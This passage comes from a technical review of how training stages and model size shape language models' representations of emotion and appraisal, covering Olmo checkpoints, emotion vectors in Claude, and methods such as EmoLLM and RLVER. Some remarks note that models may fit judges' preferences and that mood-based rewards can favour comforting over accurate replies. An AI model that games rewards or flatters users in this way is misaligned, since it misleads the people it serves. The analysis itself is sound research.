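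Examples in the prompt might settle the matter. The base models that Xu and colleagues tested named concepts well after seeing a few descriptions paired with words, and a few scenarios with ratings could likewise make the scale clear enough for the early Olmo checkpoint to use. Researchers could also test the checkpoint without numbers. A pretrained model can continue a story, so they could compare the probabilities it assigns to a guilty student apologising and a sad student apologising. They could also train probes for appraisals on the activations of each checkpoint, as Tak and colleagues did for finished models. If the distinctions turned up in the pretrained checkpoint, mid-training would have made them usable in answers but not created them.

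The comparison also covers only one model family at one size. The researchers excluded Olmo's reasoning models because they write long deliberations before answering. Their median response length was between 855 and 1,678 tokens, compared with 2 for the ordinary models, and many responses exceeded the limit. This also excluded the larger Olmo checkpoints, which exist only as reasoning models. Another developer's mid-training mix might have a different effect, and some developers may add instruction data earlier.

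### The kind of preference training that Olmo had

The Olmo result also does not clear RLHF, since none of the six checkpoints went through it in its usual form. The fifth went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. In RLHF, the best policy weights each reply by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. Turning this around, one can write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

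where $c(x)$ is the same for every reply to the prompt $x$. When this goes into the formula for the raters' choice, $c(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the language model directly to make this probability high for the recorded preferences. Under ideal conditions it produces the same policy as RLHF, so its objective is a reasonable substitute for RLHF's.

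According to Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo's preference pairs come from Delta Learning, which sets a stronger model's answer against a weaker one's, and from comparisons judged by a GPT model. If human raters prefer comforting replies to accurate ones, as the sceptics fear, these data would pass on that preference only indirectly. The final training stage rewards correct mathematics, working code and obedience to instructions, so there is no reason to expect it to change how a model appraises a failed exam. The experiment shows that one training recipe did not change the appraisal ratings, but feedback from raters who reward warmth might still change them.

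### More decisive answers and less variety

Post-training did change one thing in Olmo. The researchers measured how evenly each checkpoint spread its probability over the eleven ratings, using normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 11}\sum_{k=1}^{11} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy is 1 if all the ratings are equally likely and 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one rating. Post-training lowered the entropy by concentrating more of the probability on particular ratings.

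Suppose a base model is asked how responsible the student feels. It gives 9 a probability of 0.40 and 2 a probability of 0.35, and spreads the rest evenly over the other ratings, for an entropy of 0.68. After post-training it might give 9 a probability of 0.96, with an entropy of 0.11. The study recorded only the most probable rating, so it would score both versions as a 9 and find no change in the appraisal profile, even though post-training had nearly eliminated the probability that the student feels little responsibility.

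A change like that would make a model worse at allowing for differences between people, one of the six requirements for a coherent world model of emotion, and the separation ratio would not show this. It might partly explain why repeated sampling from a finished model reproduces so little of the disagreement among human observers. Nobody has checked this by comparing a base model's spread of ratings with people's.

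Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF also reduces variety in written answers, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. To find the stage at which this loss occurs, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below show the change in diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

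| Olmo 3 line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (ordinary chat) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The first two lines used the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different stages. The Think line learned from the reasoning traces of just two teacher models, and most of its loss of variety occurred during fine-tuning. The Instruct line learned from more varied sources and lost more variety at the DPO stage. This suggests that the data matter at least as much as the method, although the comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model reduced variety only slightly, which is evidence against blaming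 reinforcement learning in general.

Some of the lost variety is harmless, since a model that stops making arithmetic mistakes also gives less varied answers. The loss is harder to justify for emotion, because two people can appraise the same event differently without either being wrong. On a set of prompts about contested values, which resemble emotion in this respect, the Think line lost 78% of its diversity.

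The Instruct line is also the one that answered the appraisal questions. Its written answers lost about two thirds of their variety, while its appraisal profiles hardly changed. So the uniformity of models' emotion concepts is probably not just another case of the loss of variety that researchers attribute to RLHF.

### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the activity of emotion vectors in the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave both models neutral prompts and emotionally charged ones, such as a message from a user who has cut off friends and family in favour of the chatbot, and measured the activity just before each reply. The two models' activations correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the emotionally charged ones.

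Post-training shifted the activations in a consistent direction. Vectors for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, and those for expressive ones such as "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less so. The shifts on the two sets of prompts correlated at 0.90. If post-training did nothing but add the same amount $d_e$ to the activation $a_e(x)$ of emotion $e$ on every prompt $x$, then for any two prompts

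$$\big(a_e(x_1) + d_e\big) - \big(a_e(x_2) + d_e\big) = a_e(x_1) - a_e(x_2),$$

and the finished model would distinguish a guilty student's message from a sad student's exactly as the base model did. The real shift was not quite so uniform, since it was larger on the challenging prompts.

Activations just before a reply largely reflect its tone, so the shift is probably more a change in the assistant's character than in its understanding of users. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version replied that it was flattered, while the finished version replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". In 2023, ChatGPT constantly expressed a wish to stay calm, which may have been an early sign of the same kind of training.

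Warmth can also change what a model asserts without obviously changing what it recognises. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. Claude normally attributed this to coincidence and added that the fear was real. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", it still took account of the fear but wrongly suggested that the user might be "painting with extraordinary intuition". Like most of the errors in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models, this one was about facts rather than what someone felt.

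The Claude comparison also would have missed changes in the directions themselves, because the researchers applied the same vectors to both models and assumed that each vector kept its meaning through post-training. If post-training had slightly changed the direction for guilt, or moved it closer to the one for shame, they would not have detected it.

### Comparing the vectors themselves

Hollowell filled this gap for Gemma 2 by extracting the vectors from both the base and instruction-tuned versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Within each pair, the tables of similarities between all 171 emotions agreed almost perfectly, at over 0.99. On average across the three sizes, tuning raised the correlation with human valence ratings by 0.056 and lowered the correlation with arousal ratings by 0.083. Both changes fell below the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance. That threshold turned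 out to be much stricter than necessary, and a later check suggested that the shifts were real but small.

"Regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" were among the 13 emotions that tuning moved most at every model size. This could matter for the student who blames herself. But Hollowell measured movement only on the first two components, which roughly correspond to valence and arousal, so it is unknown whether the tuned models connect guilt more or less closely with a person's own responsibility.

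*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of emotional structure barely changed between the base and instruction-tuned versions in five model families. The exception was Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model in the study, in which all four changed substantially. The paper suggests that a model too small to form the structure in pretraining can acquire it in post-training, and attributes this to RLHF. But comparing a base model with its finished version can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other post-training stages. The Gemma base model's activations were also numerically unstable in some layers, so part of the change may be a measurement problem.

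*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that tuning had opposite effects in two larger models. It used silhouette scores, which are near 1 when members of a group lie close together and far from other groups, and near 0 when the groups overlap. Tuning raised the score for grouping by emotion from 0.044 to 0.091 in Llama-8B and lowered it from 0.089 to 0.038 in Gemma-9B. In Llama, tuning also weakened grouping by the test set each passage came from, so it seems to have made the grouping depend more on emotion and less on superficial features. However, all these scores are close to zero, and two models are not enough to show what tuning usually does.

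None of these comparisons can detect an effect of mid-training, because a released base model has normally been through every next-token stage its developer uses, as Olmo 3's has. The finding that base models already have emotional structure is compatible with the Olmo result, but it does not show whether broad pretraining or the curated text used afterwards produced that structure.

### Model size

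Size can change the structure even when the training method stays the same. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave models 5,000 short situations, each followed by the words "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words. With $Y_{na}$ as the probability of word $a$ in situation $n$, they calculated how often two words were likely together:

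$$C_{ab} = \sum_n Y_{na} Y_{nb}.$$

"Optimism" counted as a kind of "joy" if joy was usually likely when optimism was, but the reverse was true less often. Linking all such pairs gave a tree of broad and specific emotions.

GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1's trees grew deeper and more complex as model size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, and their groupings resembled those in a well-known psychological classification. When the largest model had to name the emotion in new scenarios, it picked the exact word out of 135 only 15.2% of the time but the right one of six broad families 87.1% of the time.

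This shows that larger models make finer distinctions in how they use emotion words, but not that they know more about why one emotion occurs rather than another. A tree can place guilt and sadness on separate branches without containing any information about appraisal. Not every measure improves with size, either. In the Gemma models Hollowell tested, a simple classifier could identify a story's emotion from the activations about equally well at all three sizes. Google also trained these models differently, teaching the two smaller ones to imitate a larger model and training the largest from scratch.

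Okawa and colleagues also report a benefit from reinforcement learning. A version of Mistral-7B trained on negotiation and persuasion recognised surprise in 33.3% of scenarios, compared with 20.0% for the original, while most other emotions stayed about the same. They had predicted this because surprise is a response to a prediction error and reinforcement learning works by reducing such errors. This explanation is not very convincing, since next-token training also reduces prediction errors, and does so more literally. The sample was also small, with 20 scenarios for each of three surprise words. The reported statistics fit the trained model recognising surprise in nine scenarios that the original missed, and missing it in one that the original recognised. The training method, called self-reinforcement, has a model learn from its own most highly rated conversations, so the model may have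 benefited from training on more negotiations, in which people often fail to get what they expected.

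## Whether training on appraisals does better

If language models lack a coherent account of emotion because nothing in their training depends on one, training on appraisals should help. Several teams have tried something like this since 2025. Most kept next-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and changed only the text or the reward. Success would therefore suggest that the usual data and rewards are inadequate, but it wouldn't be evidence against the usual training methods.

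### Writing out appraisals before replying

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, made the most complete attempt. Before it replies, their model can write a plan with five parts: the facts of the situation ($F$), the user's needs ($N$), the user's appraisals ($A$), the resulting emotion ($E$) and a strategy for the reply ($S$). Given the conversation so far, the plan's probability is meant to factor as

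$$p(F)\,p(N)\,p(A \mid F, N)\,p(E \mid A)\,p(S \mid F, N, A, E).$$

For the student who failed her exam, a plan might include her late start on studying, her wish to pass the resit, her belief that the failure was her own doing, and her guilt. The strategy might be to accept her regret and help her plan for the resit.

The term $p(E \mid A)$ expresses the central claim of appraisal theory, that the situation affects the emotion only through the appraisal. The network doesn't enforce this. The model writes the plan as ordinary text, so it can still attend to the whole conversation when it generates the emotion, and it can predict "guilt" because the story is about a failed exam, without using the appraisal.

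The first of three training steps continues pretraining on 1,300 emotional-support conversations, using the usual next-token loss. The researchers put a short summary of facts, needs, appraisals and emotion before the text, drawing on a database of emotional common sense.

The second step is supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a teacher model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The teacher wrote full plans for a tenth of the training examples, which came from empathetic conversations, technical support, medical consultations and peer reviews of research papers. It also marked the turns that needed no plan, and the model learned to reply to those directly.

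These two steps reduced factual accuracy from 87.5% to 76.1% in the medical conversations and from 94.4% to 87.5% in technical support. Accuracy recovered only in the third step, reinforcement learning, which explicitly rewards it.

### What EmoLLM's reward measures

In the third step, the model talks to a user played by gpt-5-mini for up to eight turns. The reward at turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \lambda_{\text{cog}} R_{\text{cog}} + \lambda_{\text{ARG}} R_{\text{ARG}} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} R_{\text{RP}} - \lambda_{\text{over}} R_{\text{over}},$$

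where the $\lambda$s are weights. $R_{\text{cog}}$ scores whether the reply is accurate and consistent with the conversation. $R_{\text{ARG}}$ scores the plan, including whether the emotion fits the appraisals. $R_{\text{over}}$ penalises needless planning. The reward for the whole conversation adds up the turns and includes a further term for how much the user's predicted mood improved:

$$R = \sum_t r_t + \lambda_{\text{emo}} R_{\text{emo}}.$$

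The remaining term, $R_{\text{RP}}$, rewards "reverse-perspective" reasoning. After writing a reply, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the reply will change the user's needs, appraisals and emotion. A judge, again gpt-5-mini, scores how plausible the prediction is. Looking three steps ahead worked better than looking one, but the gains shrank beyond three, which the researchers attribute to accumulating prediction errors.

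Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of candidates, here four, and learns to favour those that score above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

$R_{\text{ARG}}$ comes close to rewarding coherence, since a plan in which the student blames only herself but is furious with her teacher should score badly. But the judge sees only one plan at a time. A model could get full marks for a plan in which she blames herself and feels guilty, and full marks again for one in which she blames nobody and feels sad, even if the story had only been reworded. $R_{\text{RP}}$ has a similar gap, because it rewards plausible predictions of the user's feelings, with no real user to check them against.

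### EmoLLM's results

EmoLLM was compared with other methods on 100 new scenarios from each of the four sources. The table shows the results for empathetic conversations. All versions start from Qwen3-8B. Language models produced all the scores, and success means an evaluator considered the user's emotional problem resolved.

| Version | Success | Turns to success | User's final mood (1–5) | Empathy of replies (1–5) |
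|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88.7% | 3.03 | 4.58 | 3.84 |
| Untrained, prompted to write the plan | 91.0% | 2.41 | 4.67 | 4.10 |
| Fine-tuned on replies alone | 87.3% | 2.14 | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Best rival trained by reinforcement learning | 91.8% | 2.22 | 4.79 | 4.28 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1% | 1.87 | 4.86 | 4.92 |
| EmoLLM without the plan | 86.4% | 2.06 | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| EmoLLM without the first two steps | 90.2% | 1.93 | 4.73 | 4.79 |
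| EmoLLM without reverse-perspective rewards | 87.2% | 1.81 | 4.61 | 4.67 |

With 100 scenarios, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of two or three points, so EmoLLM's lead over its best rival here is too small to show that it does better. Its lead in empathy is much larger. In technical support and medical conversations, the rival left users in a very slightly better mood than EmoLLM did. In peer review, EmoLLM succeeded 96.2% of the time and the rival 88.3%.

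Two comparisons bear on appraisals. Removing the plan reduced mood and empathy more than removing anything else, so the plan seems to help the model write better replies. Telling the untrained model to write a plan produced about two thirds of the gain in success, so Qwen3-8B could evidently already write useful appraisals, and training mostly got it to do so more often or more effectively.

EmoLLM also outscored its own teacher, with 4.92 against 4.47 for empathy and 4.86 against 3.63 for the user's mood. The higher scores may reflect real progress, or training may have fitted the model to the judges' preferences. A small blinded check supports the first explanation. People at the lab ranked 100 sets of conversations, and EmoLLM ranked best on average, at about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the version fine-tuned on replies and 2.5 for the untrained model.

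The evaluation didn't test coherence, for example by adding that the student had been in hospital and checking whether the model's appraisal, the emotion it attributed to her and its prediction of her behaviour all changed to match. Zhang and colleagues also say that the written plans may not faithfully explain how the model reached its reply.

### Scoring the appraisals themselves

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface to Depth*, scored a model's appraisals directly. In their CogEmo data set, AI-generated text describes the scene, face, voice and words in each short video clip without naming an emotion, then explains how the person appraises the situation in terms of goals, ability to cope, responsibility and expectations. The explanation also covers arousal and the urge to act, which many theorists would count as parts of the emotion rather than appraisals. The researchers had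 300 trained volunteers compare the explanations with their own interpretations, and revised those that failed this check.

They trained a small model on about 38,500 of these clips with the next-token loss. To grade an appraisal, they turned the model's text and the reference text into lists of numbers and measured the angle between them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(\text{model's text}),\, \phi(\text{reference})\big).$$

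The trained model scored 70.6, against 56.3 for GPT-5.2. It also named the right emotion 71.4% of the time, compared with 63.1% for Qwen3-Omni, the best of the other models.

The references come from the same data set as the training text, though, so a model that has learned the data set's stock phrases has an advantage. The lead was only about 4 points for whether an event fits the person's goals but 21 points for ability to cope. GPT-5.2 might well have judged coping differently, or it might have made the same judgement in other words. The word-overlap scores that favoured EmoLLaMA's explanations had the same weakness.

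The other models' results show that better appraisals don't always come with more accurate labels. GPT-5.2 wrote better appraisals than Qwen3-Omni (56.3 against 46.1) but named the right emotion much less often (46.3% against 63.1%). This may be partly because GPT-5.2 received no sound. The main ablations for the trained model vary its architecture, not its training text, so they don't show whether its labels improved because it learned the appraisals.

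### Reasoning that leads back to the label

A model's written reasoning can also be inconsistent with its answer. In *EMO-R3*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a model trained with ordinary GRPO to name the emotion an image evokes. When they fed the reasoning back to the model without the answer, it often named a different emotion. In one case, the reasoning suggested amusement, but the model's original answer was fear.

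They had the model identify what in the image might trigger an emotion, describe how a human viewer would respond, and judge whether the feeling was pleasant and how intense. They then added a reward for reasoning from which the model, reading only the first two steps, could recover the right label. Another reward checked that the first step described the image. With the published weights, the total is

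$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{label}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{recovered label}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{matches image}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The new reward is small, and it is a second reward for accuracy because it compares the recovered emotion with the data set's label, not with the model's own answer. If the label is "fear", a model that reasons towards sadness and answers "sadness" earns nothing for being consistent.

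The table shows accuracy after training on one collection of images, EmoSet, and testing on that collection and two others.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | EmoSet | Emotion6 | WebEmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on labels | 77.2% | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.5% | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| EMO-R3 | 76.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |

The two new rewards raised average accuracy by 0.6 points over the structured prompt alone, which could be chance. Fine-tuning on labels (second row) made the model far worse on the other two collections than no training, whereas reinforcement learning on the same labels made it better. This is some evidence that imitating labels can damage what a model has already learned about emotion. But the collections use different lists of emotions, so the fine-tuned model may have done badly partly because it kept using labels from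 the list it was trained on.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for how its replies affect a simulated user, rather than for the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user, who has a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 writes down how the user feels and updates a mood score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

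This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. A version that did not write out its thoughts before replying scored 61.7. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in the test as well as in training, and when the researchers made that user more reserved and harder to please, the best model's score fell to 59.6.

The researchers call the reward verifiable because each change in mood follows from written reasoning about the user's personality and goals, but a language model does that reasoning. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable", since there is no single right reply to check against.

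RLVER's model learned to use much more praise and what the researchers call deep empathy, which includes agreeing with the user's view, but it still rarely gave advice. One might expect this from a reward based on the user's mood. Like human raters' approval, such a reward can favour a comforting reply over an accurate one.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem. Its simulated user has separate scores for negative emotion and for the relationship with the model, and some scenarios require the model to refuse something while staying kind. All 15 existing models tested left the user worse off in those scenarios.

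Their training method also gives credit to individual replies. If $r_t$ is the improvement in the user's two scores after reply $t$, and $\bar r$ is the average improvement per reply in that conversation, then the reply's advantage is

$$A_t = A_{\text{conversation}} + 15\,(r_t - \bar r).$$

The second term sums to zero over the conversation, so it shifts credit towards the replies that helped without changing the credit for the outcome. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means no change in the user. When a different model played the user, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so most of what Qwen3-8B had learned was not specific to one simulator. In the scenarios that called for a refusal, the score rose from −21.4 to about zero. When training gave no credit for individual replies, the overall score reached only −4.9.

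The simulators were biased towards their own models. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 when it simulated the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Without these self-evaluations, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with rankings from more than 4,000 human comparisons. The human comparisons covered the 15 existing models but not the newly trained ones, so they support using the simulators as judges but don't directly confirm the gain from training.

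*MICA* (2026) represents a user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, with the origin meaning that every need has been met. Each reply earns the distance by which it moves the point towards the origin. If $d_t$ is the distance after reply $t$, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T,$$

which is the total progress, whatever route the conversation took. This is a more sensible reward than the distance itself, which would credit a poor reply to a user who was already nearly satisfied. But all these methods train a model to manage emotions, and a model can get better at that without a more coherent account of what causes them.

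### Predicting the next emotional state

*Large Emotional World Model* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" in a narrower sense than this debate does, to mean a system that predicts the next state of a scene, here including a person's emotion. Each of the paper's 10,850 examples contains a clip's opening scene ($S_0$) and the person's emotion ($E_0$), what the person then does ($H$), and the new scene and emotion ($S_1$, $E_1$). The clips come from social media videos and eight television series, including *Friends* and *The Office*. GPT-5 chose the emotions from seven labels, using descriptions of faces and behaviour.

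The model predicts the new emotion first and then the new scene:

$$p(S_1, E_1 \mid S_0, E_0, H) = p(E_1 \mid S_0, E_0, H)\; p(S_1 \mid S_0, E_0, H, E_1).$$

This is true of any probabilities, so writing the prediction this way requires no assumptions about how emotion works. The loss has one part for tokens, one for the emotion label and one for the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the predicted and actual scenes. The last two parts make the system less of a pure token predictor than the others.

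The 2026 revision of the paper reports large gains over WorldGPT, the model it builds on. The scores below measure how similar the predicted scenes are to the actual ones.

| | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGPT | 0.423 | 0.218 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the new clips, no emotion input | 0.595 | 0.557 | 0.297 |
| Full model | 0.597 | 0.673 | 0.495 |
| Told the true future emotion | 0.469 | 0.752 | 0.410 |

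Nearly all of the image gain and three quarters of the video gain appear without any emotion input, so they come from training on similar clips. Emotion seems to matter more for audio. The last row is puzzling because a model that uses emotion properly should predict images and sounds at least as well when given the true emotion as when it has to infer it.

Song and colleagues also changed the starting emotion while keeping the scene and behaviour the same, and the predictions changed. This shows that the emotion input affects the predictions, but not whether the changes are correct. The system has no appraisals and no label for guilt, so it cannot represent the difference between the guilty student and the sad one. It did improve at recognising emotion in MELD, but MELD's dialogues come from the television series *Friends*, which was also in the training data.

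### What a student model learns from its teacher

In most of these systems a language model wrote the appraisals, chose the emotions or played the user. If that model's appraisals are too uniform, fine-tuning will pass this on. Let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities for what to write about a given story and $p_\theta$ the student model's. The average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p_\theta(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

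where $H(q)$ is the teacher's own uncertainty. It is lowest when the student model matches the teacher exactly. Suppose that 60% of people who tell a certain story about a failed exam blame themselves, but the teacher writes that they do 95% of the time. The ideal student model also writes it 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range further by amplifying a judge's slight preferences, as it can with human raters'.

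The worry is realistic, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that different models agree more closely in how they appraise an emotion than different groups of people do, and that some of the newest models vary least. A stronger teacher might therefore make the problem worse. None of the systems above was tested for it. One test would be to compare the spread of a model's appraisals before and after training with the spread among people.

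CogEmo's volunteers could correct a teacher model's mistakes, but CogEmo has only one reference per clip, so their disagreements are lost. The volunteers were also judging strangers on video. People's appraisals of their own experiences would be a better source. Sun and colleagues collected such appraisals and found that they helped models more than the models' own appraisals did. Their 1,000 stories would be a small training set, but could show whether a model learns something from human appraisals that it doesn't learn from a teacher model's.

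### Calculating emotions with an explicit model

Hota and colleagues propose departing more clearly from standard training by building a computational model of appraisal into the language model's picture of the user. Computational models of appraisal go back to the Affective Reasoner of the 1990s, which gave software agents emotions by applying rules to their appraisals. A later model, EMA, continually reinterprets an agent's relation to its surroundings. More recently, Zhang and colleagues combined appraisal theory with reinforcement learning and compared the results with human answers that Hota's team later used to test language models.

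In the exam example, the language model could estimate from the student's message how likely she is to blame herself. A program containing the earlier table would then calculate her probable emotions, and the language model would write the reply. The program always gives the same probabilities for the same estimate. It also answers every "what if" question from the same table, so its answers cannot contradict one another.

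The language model still has to supply the estimate. If rewording the message changes that estimate from 0.8 to 0.4, the program's output for guilt drops from 0.58 to 0.34, so the combined system is inconsistent even though the program is not. Someone also has to choose the appraisals and the links. Houlihan and colleagues needed 19 appraisals for a single television game, which is much more orderly than everyday life. Hota and colleagues tested only existing language models, so the proposed benefit of adding such a program to one is still untested.

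A program like this could also generate training examples, such as pairs of stories that differ in one appraisal, with compatible answers to several questions about each. Training on them would be ordinary fine-tuning, but the data would directly reward coherence. The model would also learn any errors in the program's theory of emotion.

### Predicting sentences instead of tokens

The other departure changes what a model predicts. In *Large Concept Models* (2024), Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta treat each sentence as a concept. An encoder turns it into a list of numbers, and the model predicts the numbers for the next sentence. In the simplest version, with $s_t$ for the representation of sentence $t$, the loss is

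$$L = \big\lVert f_\theta(s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) - s_t \big\rVert^2.$$

This might help with emotion, because "I should have started earlier" and "It's my own fault for leaving it so late" share few words but express the same appraisal. A model that predicts tokens has to learn that they are equivalent, while a good encoder would already place them close together.

The simple version's loss is lowest when it predicts the average of all the possible next sentences. If half of the students in a certain kind of story apologise and the other half withdraw, the best prediction lies between the two and may not correspond to anything a person would do. A token predictor can instead give each continuation a probability of one half. Barrault's team also tried diffusion models, which can generate different continuations and so avoid this averaging.

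The models' concepts are sentences rather than emotions or appraisals, and the models were tested mainly on summarising and expanding text. The approach also depends on what the encoder preserves. If the encoder gives a guilty student's sentence and a sad student's sentence nearly the same numbers, training a model to predict those numbers will teach it little about the difference.
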